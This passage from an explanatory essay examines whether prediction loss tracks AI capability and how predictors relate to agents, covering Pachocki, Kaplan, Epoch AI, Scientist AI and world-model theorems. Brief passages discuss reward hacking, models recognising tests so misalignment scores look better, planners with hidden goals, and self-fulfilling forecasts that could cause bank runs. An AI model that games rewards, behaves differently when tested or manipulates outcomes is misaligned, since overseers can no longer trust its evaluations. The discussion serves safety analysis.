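Better predictions of the routine tokens reduce the loss twice as much as better predictions of the decisive ones, but leave the model as bad at proofs as before. Better predictions of the decisive tokens make success about ten million times more likely. So the size of a fall in loss doesn't determine how much ability improves. In practice, how closely ability follows loss depends a lot on whether training improves both kinds of prediction together.

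### Thirty models and twelve benchmarks

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character about 30 openly available language models needed to encode text, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They matched the text to the ability: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area, average score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose. The correlation was about −0.95, so bits per character accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. Qin and Zhang cite the result as a sign that compression ability is a useful measure of intelligence.

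A correlation between better prediction and higher test scores doesn't establish that better prediction causes the higher scores. A larger training budget can improve both, just as it can produce a general factor in test scores. But model size and budget probably don't fully explain the correlation. When the data, tokenizer and architecture are the same, a small model trained for longer and a large one trained more briefly tend to do equally well on a task when they reach the same loss.

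The models in the 2024 comparison also got most of their ability from pretraining. Developers have since put far more effort into the stages after pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki makes the bolder claim that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from progress on compression. In his account, a company pretrains a compressor and then draws out its latent abilities with prompts, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning. His evidence is the loss OpenAI measures for its *base models* (pretrained models before any further training) on a part of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

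| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

(The probabilities assume natural logarithms. They are geometric means, so they describe the typical token only loosely.)

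Over 1,000 tokens of code, the rise from 40% to 47%, or the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, saves about 216 bits. This is roughly nine times what better prediction of the decisive tokens saved in the example.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it switched to the model at 0.76. The timing supports Pachocki's view, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had changed only the base model, and he doesn't say whether the training after pretraining also improved. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects in the newsletter thezvi that everything about these models improves over time, so loss and mathematical ability could both improve without one causing the other.

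Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Loss can therefore help people predict that something will change and decide when to be careful, but it is little help in deciding what to test.

He lists four weaknesses of the measure:

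- Developers use different test data and different training mixtures, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Writing out reasoning before an answer greatly increases what a model can do, but doesn't lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on the test code.

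The unknown floor affects how we read every later figure. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with smaller reductions corresponding to larger leaps in intelligence.

Whether better prediction indicates greater capability also depends on the test data. In a footnote, Pachocki explains that predicting code, OpenAI's preferred measure, is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He would use general text to compare them with later models.

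### Equal losses, unequal scores

Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects mainly that the limits would miss what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

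| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. Across these four models, loss and score are almost uncorrelated (about 0.08), though the models were chosen to illustrate a point and aren't a fair sample. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

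Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so o1 and GPT-4o must have the same loss if OpenAI built them on the same base model, as the figures suggest. Comparing them shows that later training can add a great deal to a score, but it doesn't show that loss is a bad measure of the base model. Of the two models that answer directly, the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, as Pachocki would expect.

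Kaplan summarizes the relationship by saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. That seems right, though a developer has to do some competent work to reach the lower bound. A base model that predicts text extremely well may still follow a question with more questions instead of answering it, because many documents do.

### What the capability index measures

The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. It uses *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In its simplest form, a model with ability C gets an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

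1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Its ability must equal the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. Model Y has a score only on the hard benchmark, also 50%, so it is 2 units better than X, and we can predict a score of 88% on the easy one. The method fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, so it can compare models that have no test in common.

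The units have no natural size, so the ten points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may not represent the same difference in ability as ten points higher up the scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

A bigger problem is that benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning also needs answers that a program can check, so an index of such tasks will tend to capture its gains in full, but may miss improvements in a base model that nobody has written a test for. GPT-4.5 could have improved at many things the benchmarks leave out, so neither number is a neutral test of the other.

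### How a company could move its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that a developer could change its model's loss by organising training or formatting the evaluation differently.

A result on training mixtures makes it easy to see how. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a *data mixing law* that predicts the loss on one kind of data from the make-up of the training set. If we look only at code and its share r of the training data, the law has the form

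loss on code = c + k × e^(−t × r)

where researchers estimate c, k and t from small training runs. Suppose c and k are both 0.5 and t is 2. A model with 20% code in its training data then has a loss of about 0.84, and a model with 40% has about 0.72. That is a larger fall than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it comes from changing the recipe without any general advance. The extra code also displaces other text, which the model may then predict worse. A company that wanted to stay above an agreed limit could do the opposite and leave some of the code for a later stage of training.

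The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a system to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. The article also reports misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated tests of four Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so part of that improvement may not be real.

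This third objection concerns safety policy, and it could be correct even if loss measured capability perfectly. Only the first two objections concern the relationship between prediction and capability.

### Three flat years and a steep fall

For OpenAI's models, loss and capability mostly didn't speed up and slow down together, as they should have if loss drove capability closely. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During those years, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

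This is stronger evidence than the four models in the table, because nobody picked the years to make a point. It still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that developers made several changes within the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning.

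Then the loss began to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the rate of decline changed in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year in log-perplexity to about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, log-perplexity would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to the window that Pachocki is watching, compared with about five or six months at the new rate.

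The ratio of seven depends on an unusually slow baseline. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then stayed almost level. One straight line through that whole period hides the early drop. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and applied two years of research all at once, with plenty of computing power available. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't insist that it is true. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed to the design of the newest models.

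The way OpenAI measured loss may also have affected the shape of the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a model needs 1,200 bits for a file, its loss is 1.2 bits per token when the tokenizer produces 1,000 tokens and 1.5 when it produces 800 longer ones, even though the prediction is equally good. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, so an uncorrected change would make the later models look worse and the flat years look flatter than they were. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

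The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would solve the tokenizer problem. Microsoft has shown that companies can compare base models directly when they share test data. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

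Companies that won't share their data may still be able to convert between measures. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) finds that a model's loss on one data set predicts its loss on another through a *shifted power law*. If we subtract a constant floor from each loss, one remainder is proportional to a power of the other. The relationship held even between models trained entirely on code and models trained on none. This makes Pachocki's hope of comparing base models across companies more plausible, but someone has to measure a few models on both data sets to find the constants.

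### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning greatly raises scores without lowering the loss. They are consistent with Pachocki's account, in which the base model already had the ability and reinforcement learning only drew it out. Testing with many attempts at each problem, rather than one, can show whether reinforcement learning added the ability or drew it out.

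Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. The table gives the expected share of problems that each model solves at least once.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

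The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a correct answer on the first attempt. But it solves no problems that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve three that the base model could.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Lucky guesses could explain some of this in mathematics, where the answer is often a small whole number, but they don't explain it well in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave high probability to the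 solutions the trained models wrote.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematical tasks where the starting model was already strong, the range shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

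The two results are therefore compatible. But *ProRL* is limited as evidence about pretraining, because its starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger system. Some of the abilities that reinforcement learning drew out may have come from that earlier training.

The idea that a solution is "already there" in a base model is also unclear, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to every possible string, including every proof. Code length is more useful because it measures how likely the model is to produce a given solution. A solution with a code length of 10 bits under the base model will turn up about once in 1,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning can find and reward it. At 100 bits, the solution will almost never turn up by chance, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

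But training in stages can make the 100-bit solution practical to find. Suppose it consists of ten steps of 10 bits each, and that easier problems need only one of these steps. Reinforcement learning on the easier problems can raise the probability of each step to one half. Each step is then 1 bit and the whole solution is 10 bits, so the model will find it after about 1,000 attempts. Before this training, the model could already produce each step, but not the full combination in any practical number of attempts.

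In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They first taught it a set of functions that transform strings, with meaningless names so that it couldn't know them beforehand. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen together, and this ability carried over to longer chains. Next-token training on the same problems didn't have that effect. The setting is artificial, but it let the researchers control what the model knew at the start, which isn't possible in experiments on real mathematics.

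Reinforcement learning can create new abilities. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and random play, with no human games, and became stronger than any person. It is less clear how much this happens in language models, and the answer probably depends on the amount of training. The 2025 experiments used small models and far less reinforcement learning than companies use now, so a failure to find new abilities in those models is only weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

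The gains also seem to depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI checked four measures of progress for acceleration and found none in one of them, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. In that benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

The dispute does less damage to the compression definition than it first seems to, because a system's own attempts and their results are also past data. A model that has learned from millions of attempted proofs which steps tend to work has found regularities in that record, and can use them to predict which step will work next. OpenAI's measure can't detect this, because it tests base models on human-written and machine-written code. The figures for o1 and o3 therefore show that pretraining loss doesn't measure all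 of a system's capability, but intelligence could still be compression relative to some body of data. Defenders of that claim now have to say which body of data they mean.

### Measuring a whole system in bits

Qin and Zhang extend code length to a whole working system, including its tools, documents, search and feedback. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the system and know the question. The sender also knows the right answer, and sends the fewest bits that let the receiver's system reproduce it. A better system requires a shorter message. They measure a component's value by comparing the average message length with and without it.

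In one experiment, a language model encoded the moves of 100 chess games. It needed 9.83 bits per move when it treated the games as ordinary text, and 6.55 when a chess program restricted it to legal moves. The saving of 3.28 bits means that the model had typically put only about a tenth of its probability on legal moves. All of the improvement came from the rules. Choosing at random among the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position would take about 5 bits, so the model's probabilities for those moves were worse than chance.

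Another experiment priced the documents that a search engine might return for a question.

| Documents supplied | Average bits for the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 24.46 |
| Irrelevant | 21.52 |
| Relevant | 6.17 |
| Relevant and irrelevant together | 7.34 |

Relevant documents saved 18.29 bits, which means they made the right answer about 320,000 times more probable. They helped on all 100 questions. Irrelevant documents helped on 76, perhaps by suggesting the general topic, and hurt on the other 24.

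This method can detect progress that success rates don't show. If a component raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10, the benchmark score will be close to zero both times, but the code length will fall by 90 bits. The ten-step solution is an example, and a developer who tracked code length could see it becoming achievable.

Qin and Zhang can also accept any output that passes a stated check, instead of requiring a word-for-word match. In one test, a system had to produce a protein sequence that belonged to the right family. It could send the number of a successful attempt or, if all 32 attempts failed, the exact sequence. Letting the system read why an attempt had failed, and repair it, raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average message from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all of that reduction comes from avoiding failures, each of which takes more than 1,000 bits to send,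 so the code length here provides little information beyond the success rate.

More computing power also shortens the message. Qin and Zhang had a system compress short stories into summaries from which the receiver could regenerate a story with the same characters, events and ending. The summaries averaged 292 bits when the system tried one per story, 175 bits when it tried 8, and 128 bits when it tried 64. A system's code length therefore depends on how much computing it is allowed, and a single number for its capability leaves this out.

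The experiments are small, and Qin and Zhang warn against applying the numbers to deployed systems. The value of a component also depends on which others are already present. More fundamentally, the message length doesn't include the size of the tools. A system with a database of all the answers would need almost no bits, just as Llama 2 compresses Wikipedia very well if we ignore the size of its parameters. The measure is fair only if the test answers are new to every part of the system.

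Within that limit, it ties prediction much more closely to capability. If any output that passes a check counts as correct, the ideal message length is roughly the logarithm of the number of attempts the system needs. A shorter message then means greater capability at that task almost by definition. A lower value of OpenAI's loss doesn't guarantee this, because the loss gives every token of code the same weight, whether or not anything depends on that token.

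## Can intelligence and agency exist without each other?

The two definitions allow intelligence without agency, and agency without intelligence. In practice, though, it may be impossible to build a very capable agent without a good predictor inside it, and it may be hard to keep a very good predictor from becoming an agent.

### A rock, a forecaster and two thermostats

In a certain town, frost forms on one winter night in five. A house there has a rock in the garden and a plain thermostat in the hall, which turns on the heating when the hall is colder than 18°. The owner also has a weather forecaster, a program trained on years of local records. Every evening it reads the air pressure and cloud cover and prints the probability of frost. A second, more elaborate thermostat uses that number to decide whether to heat the house all night.

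| | Kept from past data | Present data it processes | Objective | Way to act | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Nothing | None | None | None | None |
| Plain thermostat | Nothing | Hall temperature | Disputed | Heating | Heat if the hall is below 18° |
| Forecaster | Regularities in local weather | Pressure and cloud | None | Only printing | None |
| Forecasting thermostat | The same regularities | Pressure and cloud | Low total cost | Heating | Heat if that costs less than the expected damage |

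The forecaster prints an 80% chance of frost on one evening in five and a 5% chance on the others, and both figures are right on average. Recording whether there was frost takes an average of 0.72 bits a night for someone who knows only how common frost is, and 0.37 bits for someone who also has the forecasts. The forecaster is therefore fairly intelligent relative to local weather records. It also processes present data every evening, but it has no objective, so it isn't an agent.

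Accuracy is not the finished forecaster's objective. The training program adjusted the forecaster until it encoded past weather in fewer bits, but the forecaster doesn't choose what to print in order to improve its score. It also fails the counterfactual test for having an objective. If printing 5% somehow prevented the frost, 5% would be the more accurate forecast, but the forecaster would still print 80%.

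Three additions turn it into an agent:

- an objective, which here is the lowest total cost, when a night's heating costs £2 and a frost does £10 of damage to an unheated house
- a way to act, which is a switch for the heating
- a rule for choosing, which is to heat the house whenever the expected damage is more than £2, or in other words when the probability of frost is above 20%

Without forecasts, heating every night and never heating at night both cost £2 a night on average. The plain thermostat reacts too late to save the pipes, so it does no better. The forecasting thermostat heats on one evening in five, which costs £2, and stays off on the others, when the expected loss is 50p. Its average cost is 80p a night.

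The rule takes one line of code, but it contains a prediction the forecaster never makes, that heating prevents the damage. An agent needs some knowledge of what its actions do, whether from its designers or from experience.

A neighbour could make different additions to the same forecaster, connecting it to a hose that floods a skating rink whenever frost is likely enough to justify the water bill. The heating system and the rink would use identical forecasts, one to counter the cold and the other to take advantage of it.

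### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) that language models are much like this forecaster. He compares intelligence with physical strength. Barak is far weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but Barak and a forklift together are stronger than her. Strength in this sense belongs to the whole system, and a machine with no aims of its own can supply most of it.

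A model trained to continue a sequence can likewise supply intelligence to whoever uses it, since people can phrase almost any problem as a sequence to continue. The user may be a person, or an AI agent made from the same model by further training or just by prompting. Barak concludes that many agents with competing objectives are likely to share the same few predictors, and that this makes a future with many powers more likely than one with a single dominant AI. He adds that a future with many powers might not be any safer.

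Barak's argument relied on next-token prediction taking up the vast majority of the computing power used to train these models. Reinforcement learning is now used more heavily, so his forklift comparison fits a leading model of late 2026 less well than it fit GPT-4, but this doesn't show that a pure predictor has to be weak.

The parts of agency can also be split between different people or machines. An effective agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and some capacity to carry out its decisions. When a patient is unconscious, the goals come from the patient's wishes and the doctor provides the rest. A company has a goal, but its board does the planning and its employees carry out the plans. At the house, the owner sets the goal, the forecaster provides most of the awareness, one line of code does the planning and the heating carries out the decision.

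A planner with goals of its own can slant its plans, which is why people who hire an adviser worry about ulterior motives. Someone can plan for a goal without sharing it, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But the training that produces a strong general planner might also give it goals that nobody intended, and such a planner could look just like an honest one from the outside.

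### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to be a very good forecaster without agency. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving shorter ones more weight as Solomonoff induction does. This makes Scientist AI close to an engineering plan for intelligence defined as compression.

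Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, the things a system can do. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can only answer questions with probabilities.

On this account, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained to count one class twice as heavily does. If developers retrained the frost forecaster to count frosty nights double, it would forecast a 33% chance of frost when the real chance was 20%. The difference reflects a very mild preference that comes from the weighting rather than the weather.

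TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea. In July 2026 his team published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument has two main requirements. First, the training data must distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats goals expressed in human writing as evidence to explain and doesn't adopt them. Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. This excludes reinforcement learning on real outcomes and subtler feedback, such as comparing several versions after release and keeping the most accurate.

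The central theorem has the form

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level, and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Each level of loss has to be considered separately because predictors with equal loss can behave differently, just as they can differ in capability.

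Bengio's team expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and random errors wouldn't be coordinated. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both expectations are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a large neural network. The paper also specifies what the data-labeling step must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. Scientist AI is therefore still a design, and the theorem about it doesn't cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse.

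It doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor, either. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described building one by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding back the results. They want to permit a restricted version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, which people can audit, will handle actions such as searching or using tools, and that a guardrail will withhold any answer whose estimated risk is too high. The forecasting thermostat is arranged the same way, with an objective and rule that anyone can read.

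### What a competent agent has to know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agency can exist without intelligence. In his view, the world is its own best model, and a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses without storing a representation of its surroundings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't work for an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals. They assume that:

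- the environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other
- the agent can see which state it is in, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

Someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

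√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an old boiler lights 70% of the time when someone presses the ignition. An agent that handles goals of 101 steps with at least 90% of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.1) reveals this figure to within 0.07. If it can handle 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success still reveals the figure to within 0.07 if it can handle 1,001 steps.

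The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we tell a household robot to press a boiler's ignition 100 times and make the boiler light either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must start by raising its left arm if it is aiming for "at most r" or its right arm if it is aiming for "more than r". It can't influence how often the boiler lights, so the best it can do is aim for the more likely result.

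| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Arm a perfect robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% | Right |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | Right |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | Left |
| 80 | 99% | 1% | Left |

The robot changes arms at 70, so we learn, without touching the boiler, that it lights about 70% of the time. A less reliable robot may raise the wrong arm when the two chances are close, so we can locate the change only within a range. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

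Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's third assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is less than one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we would learn nothing from its choice. Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect robot would rather aim for ten successful ignitions in a row than for three failures in a row, but would rather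 aim for three failures than for eleven successes. These two choices imply that the boiler lights between 69.8% and 71.2% of the time.

The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. An agent choosing between "at most 70" and "more than 70" is in effect answering a question about probability, so an agent that does well at such tasks must have the answers in some form. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that is good at cooking and driving has an equally complete model of kitchens and roads. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

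Cifuentes extended the result to environments that the agent can't fully see, but the goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent could succeed without ever finding out that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing how the hidden part of the environment works. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

Even so, the theorem is much stronger than the best-known earlier result of this kind, the *good regulator theorem* that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as orderly as possible doesn't act at random. They then called the regulator's fixed rule a model. But that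 rule might be to do the same thing in every situation, so a heater stuck at the right setting would count as a model of a greenhouse that always needs the same amount of heat.

The new theorem does not cover plain thermostats, because it applies only to agents that can pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next moment without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Such an agent needs information about which action is most likely to work, but not about how likely it is to work. A thermostat needs even less information, only that heating a cold hall is better than not heating it. Agency without intelligence is therefore possible, but only for agents that do something simple.

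### Why a model doesn't determine a goal

The theorem gives no reason to expect the reverse, that every good predictor is an agent. Richens and colleagues describe how finding any one of a world model, a goal and a policy takes the other two. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a model and a policy, and their own method finds a model from a policy and its goals.

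The frost forecaster provides only a model. That model works equally well for the owner, whose goal is to avoid damage and whose policy is to heat on cold nights, and for the neighbour, whose goal is to make ice and whose policy is to flood the rink on cold nights. Making the model more accurate would not favour one goal and policy over the other.

Even the robot in the proof acts only after someone else instructs it to pursue a goal. The theorem shows that general competence requires a model, but it leaves open where goals come from.

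Developers can choose to keep the world model and the policy separate or to combine them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) explores both options for language agents, with the world model as a separate simulator or as part of the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that recent systems blur the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions.

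### How predictors turn into agents

The simplest way to get agency from a predictor is to have it predict an agent and act on the predictions, as with the program that plays whatever move it expects from a grandmaster. If the forecaster's records also list when the owner turned on the heating, someone can connect its predictions to the heating, and it will control the heating roughly as the owner would. Its objective then comes from the data, without anyone having specified it.

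The same thing happens with language models at a much larger scale. Bengio and colleagues don't count a model of human text as goal-directed in itself. But if the prompt states some goals, the model's output is a sample of what a person with those goals would probably have written, and a simple program can carry it out. Bengio's requirement to keep "someone wrote X" separate from "X is true" is meant to prevent agency from arising this way. A predictor can then forecast that a person would lie to keep their job without itself lying.

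Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is low, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If the figure is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. A forecast of either 5% or 99% would therefore be accurate.

But their code lengths differ. Recording what happens to the bank takes 0.29 bits on average after a forecast of 5%, but only 0.08 after a forecast of 99%. If developers tested many forecasters on many banks and kept those that needed the fewest bits to record what happened next, they would end up with forecasters that cause bank runs. Each forecaster might only turn inputs into numbers, but the selection process would lead to more bank failures. This wouldn't happen with a forecaster trained on a fixed set of old records,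 or with the frost forecaster, because forecasts don't affect frost.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but it makes some forecasts wrong. For example, a traffic forecast that leaves out its effect on readers will predict an empty road, which the readers then fill. In the 2026 paper, the system works out what would happen if it published each possible forecast. If several would come true, separate code picks one by stated criteria, and if none would, it can pick the one that comes closest. This is a better solution, but choosing a forecast of 5% over one of 99% requires a preference for solvent banks, which prediction can't provide. The system as a whole then has an objective, though people can inspect it.

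Finally, gathering data is a form of action. Suppose the forecaster can send up one weather balloon a day, over either the sea or the mountains. It estimates that a reading from the sea would cut its average code length for frost from 0.37 bits to 0.30, and a reading from the mountains to 0.20. A program that always picks the larger saving has an objective, a way to act and a rule for choosing, so it is an agent. It is harmless as long as it can only send balloons. But a system with wider powers that tried to maximise its long-term accuracy might do better by making the world more predictable than by studying it, a danger that Bengio and colleagues also point out.

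### Acting to make predictions come true

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats this as the normal condition of living things. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes two ways an organism can reduce the error in its predictions. It can change its model to fit the world, through perception and learning, or it can act to make the world fit its model. Both reduce a single quantity, called *free energy* in the most general version of the theory. Free energy is never smaller than the surprise of an observation, which is the observation's code length under the organism's model.

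Suppose a thermostat's model gives probability 0.99 to a warm hall and 0.01 to a cold one. Encoding a warm hall then takes 0.014 bits, and encoding a cold one takes 6.6. The thermostat can avoid the longer encoding by updating its model to make a cold hall more probable or by turning on the heating. In one version of the theory, the choice depends on how precise the prediction is. Contrary evidence changes a precise prediction little, so the system acts instead.

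The standard objection to active inference is that an animal could best avoid surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there, where it would starve. Defenders reply that evolution has built firm expectations of being fed, warm and safe into the animal's model, so hunger is very surprising to it and it leaves the room to find food.

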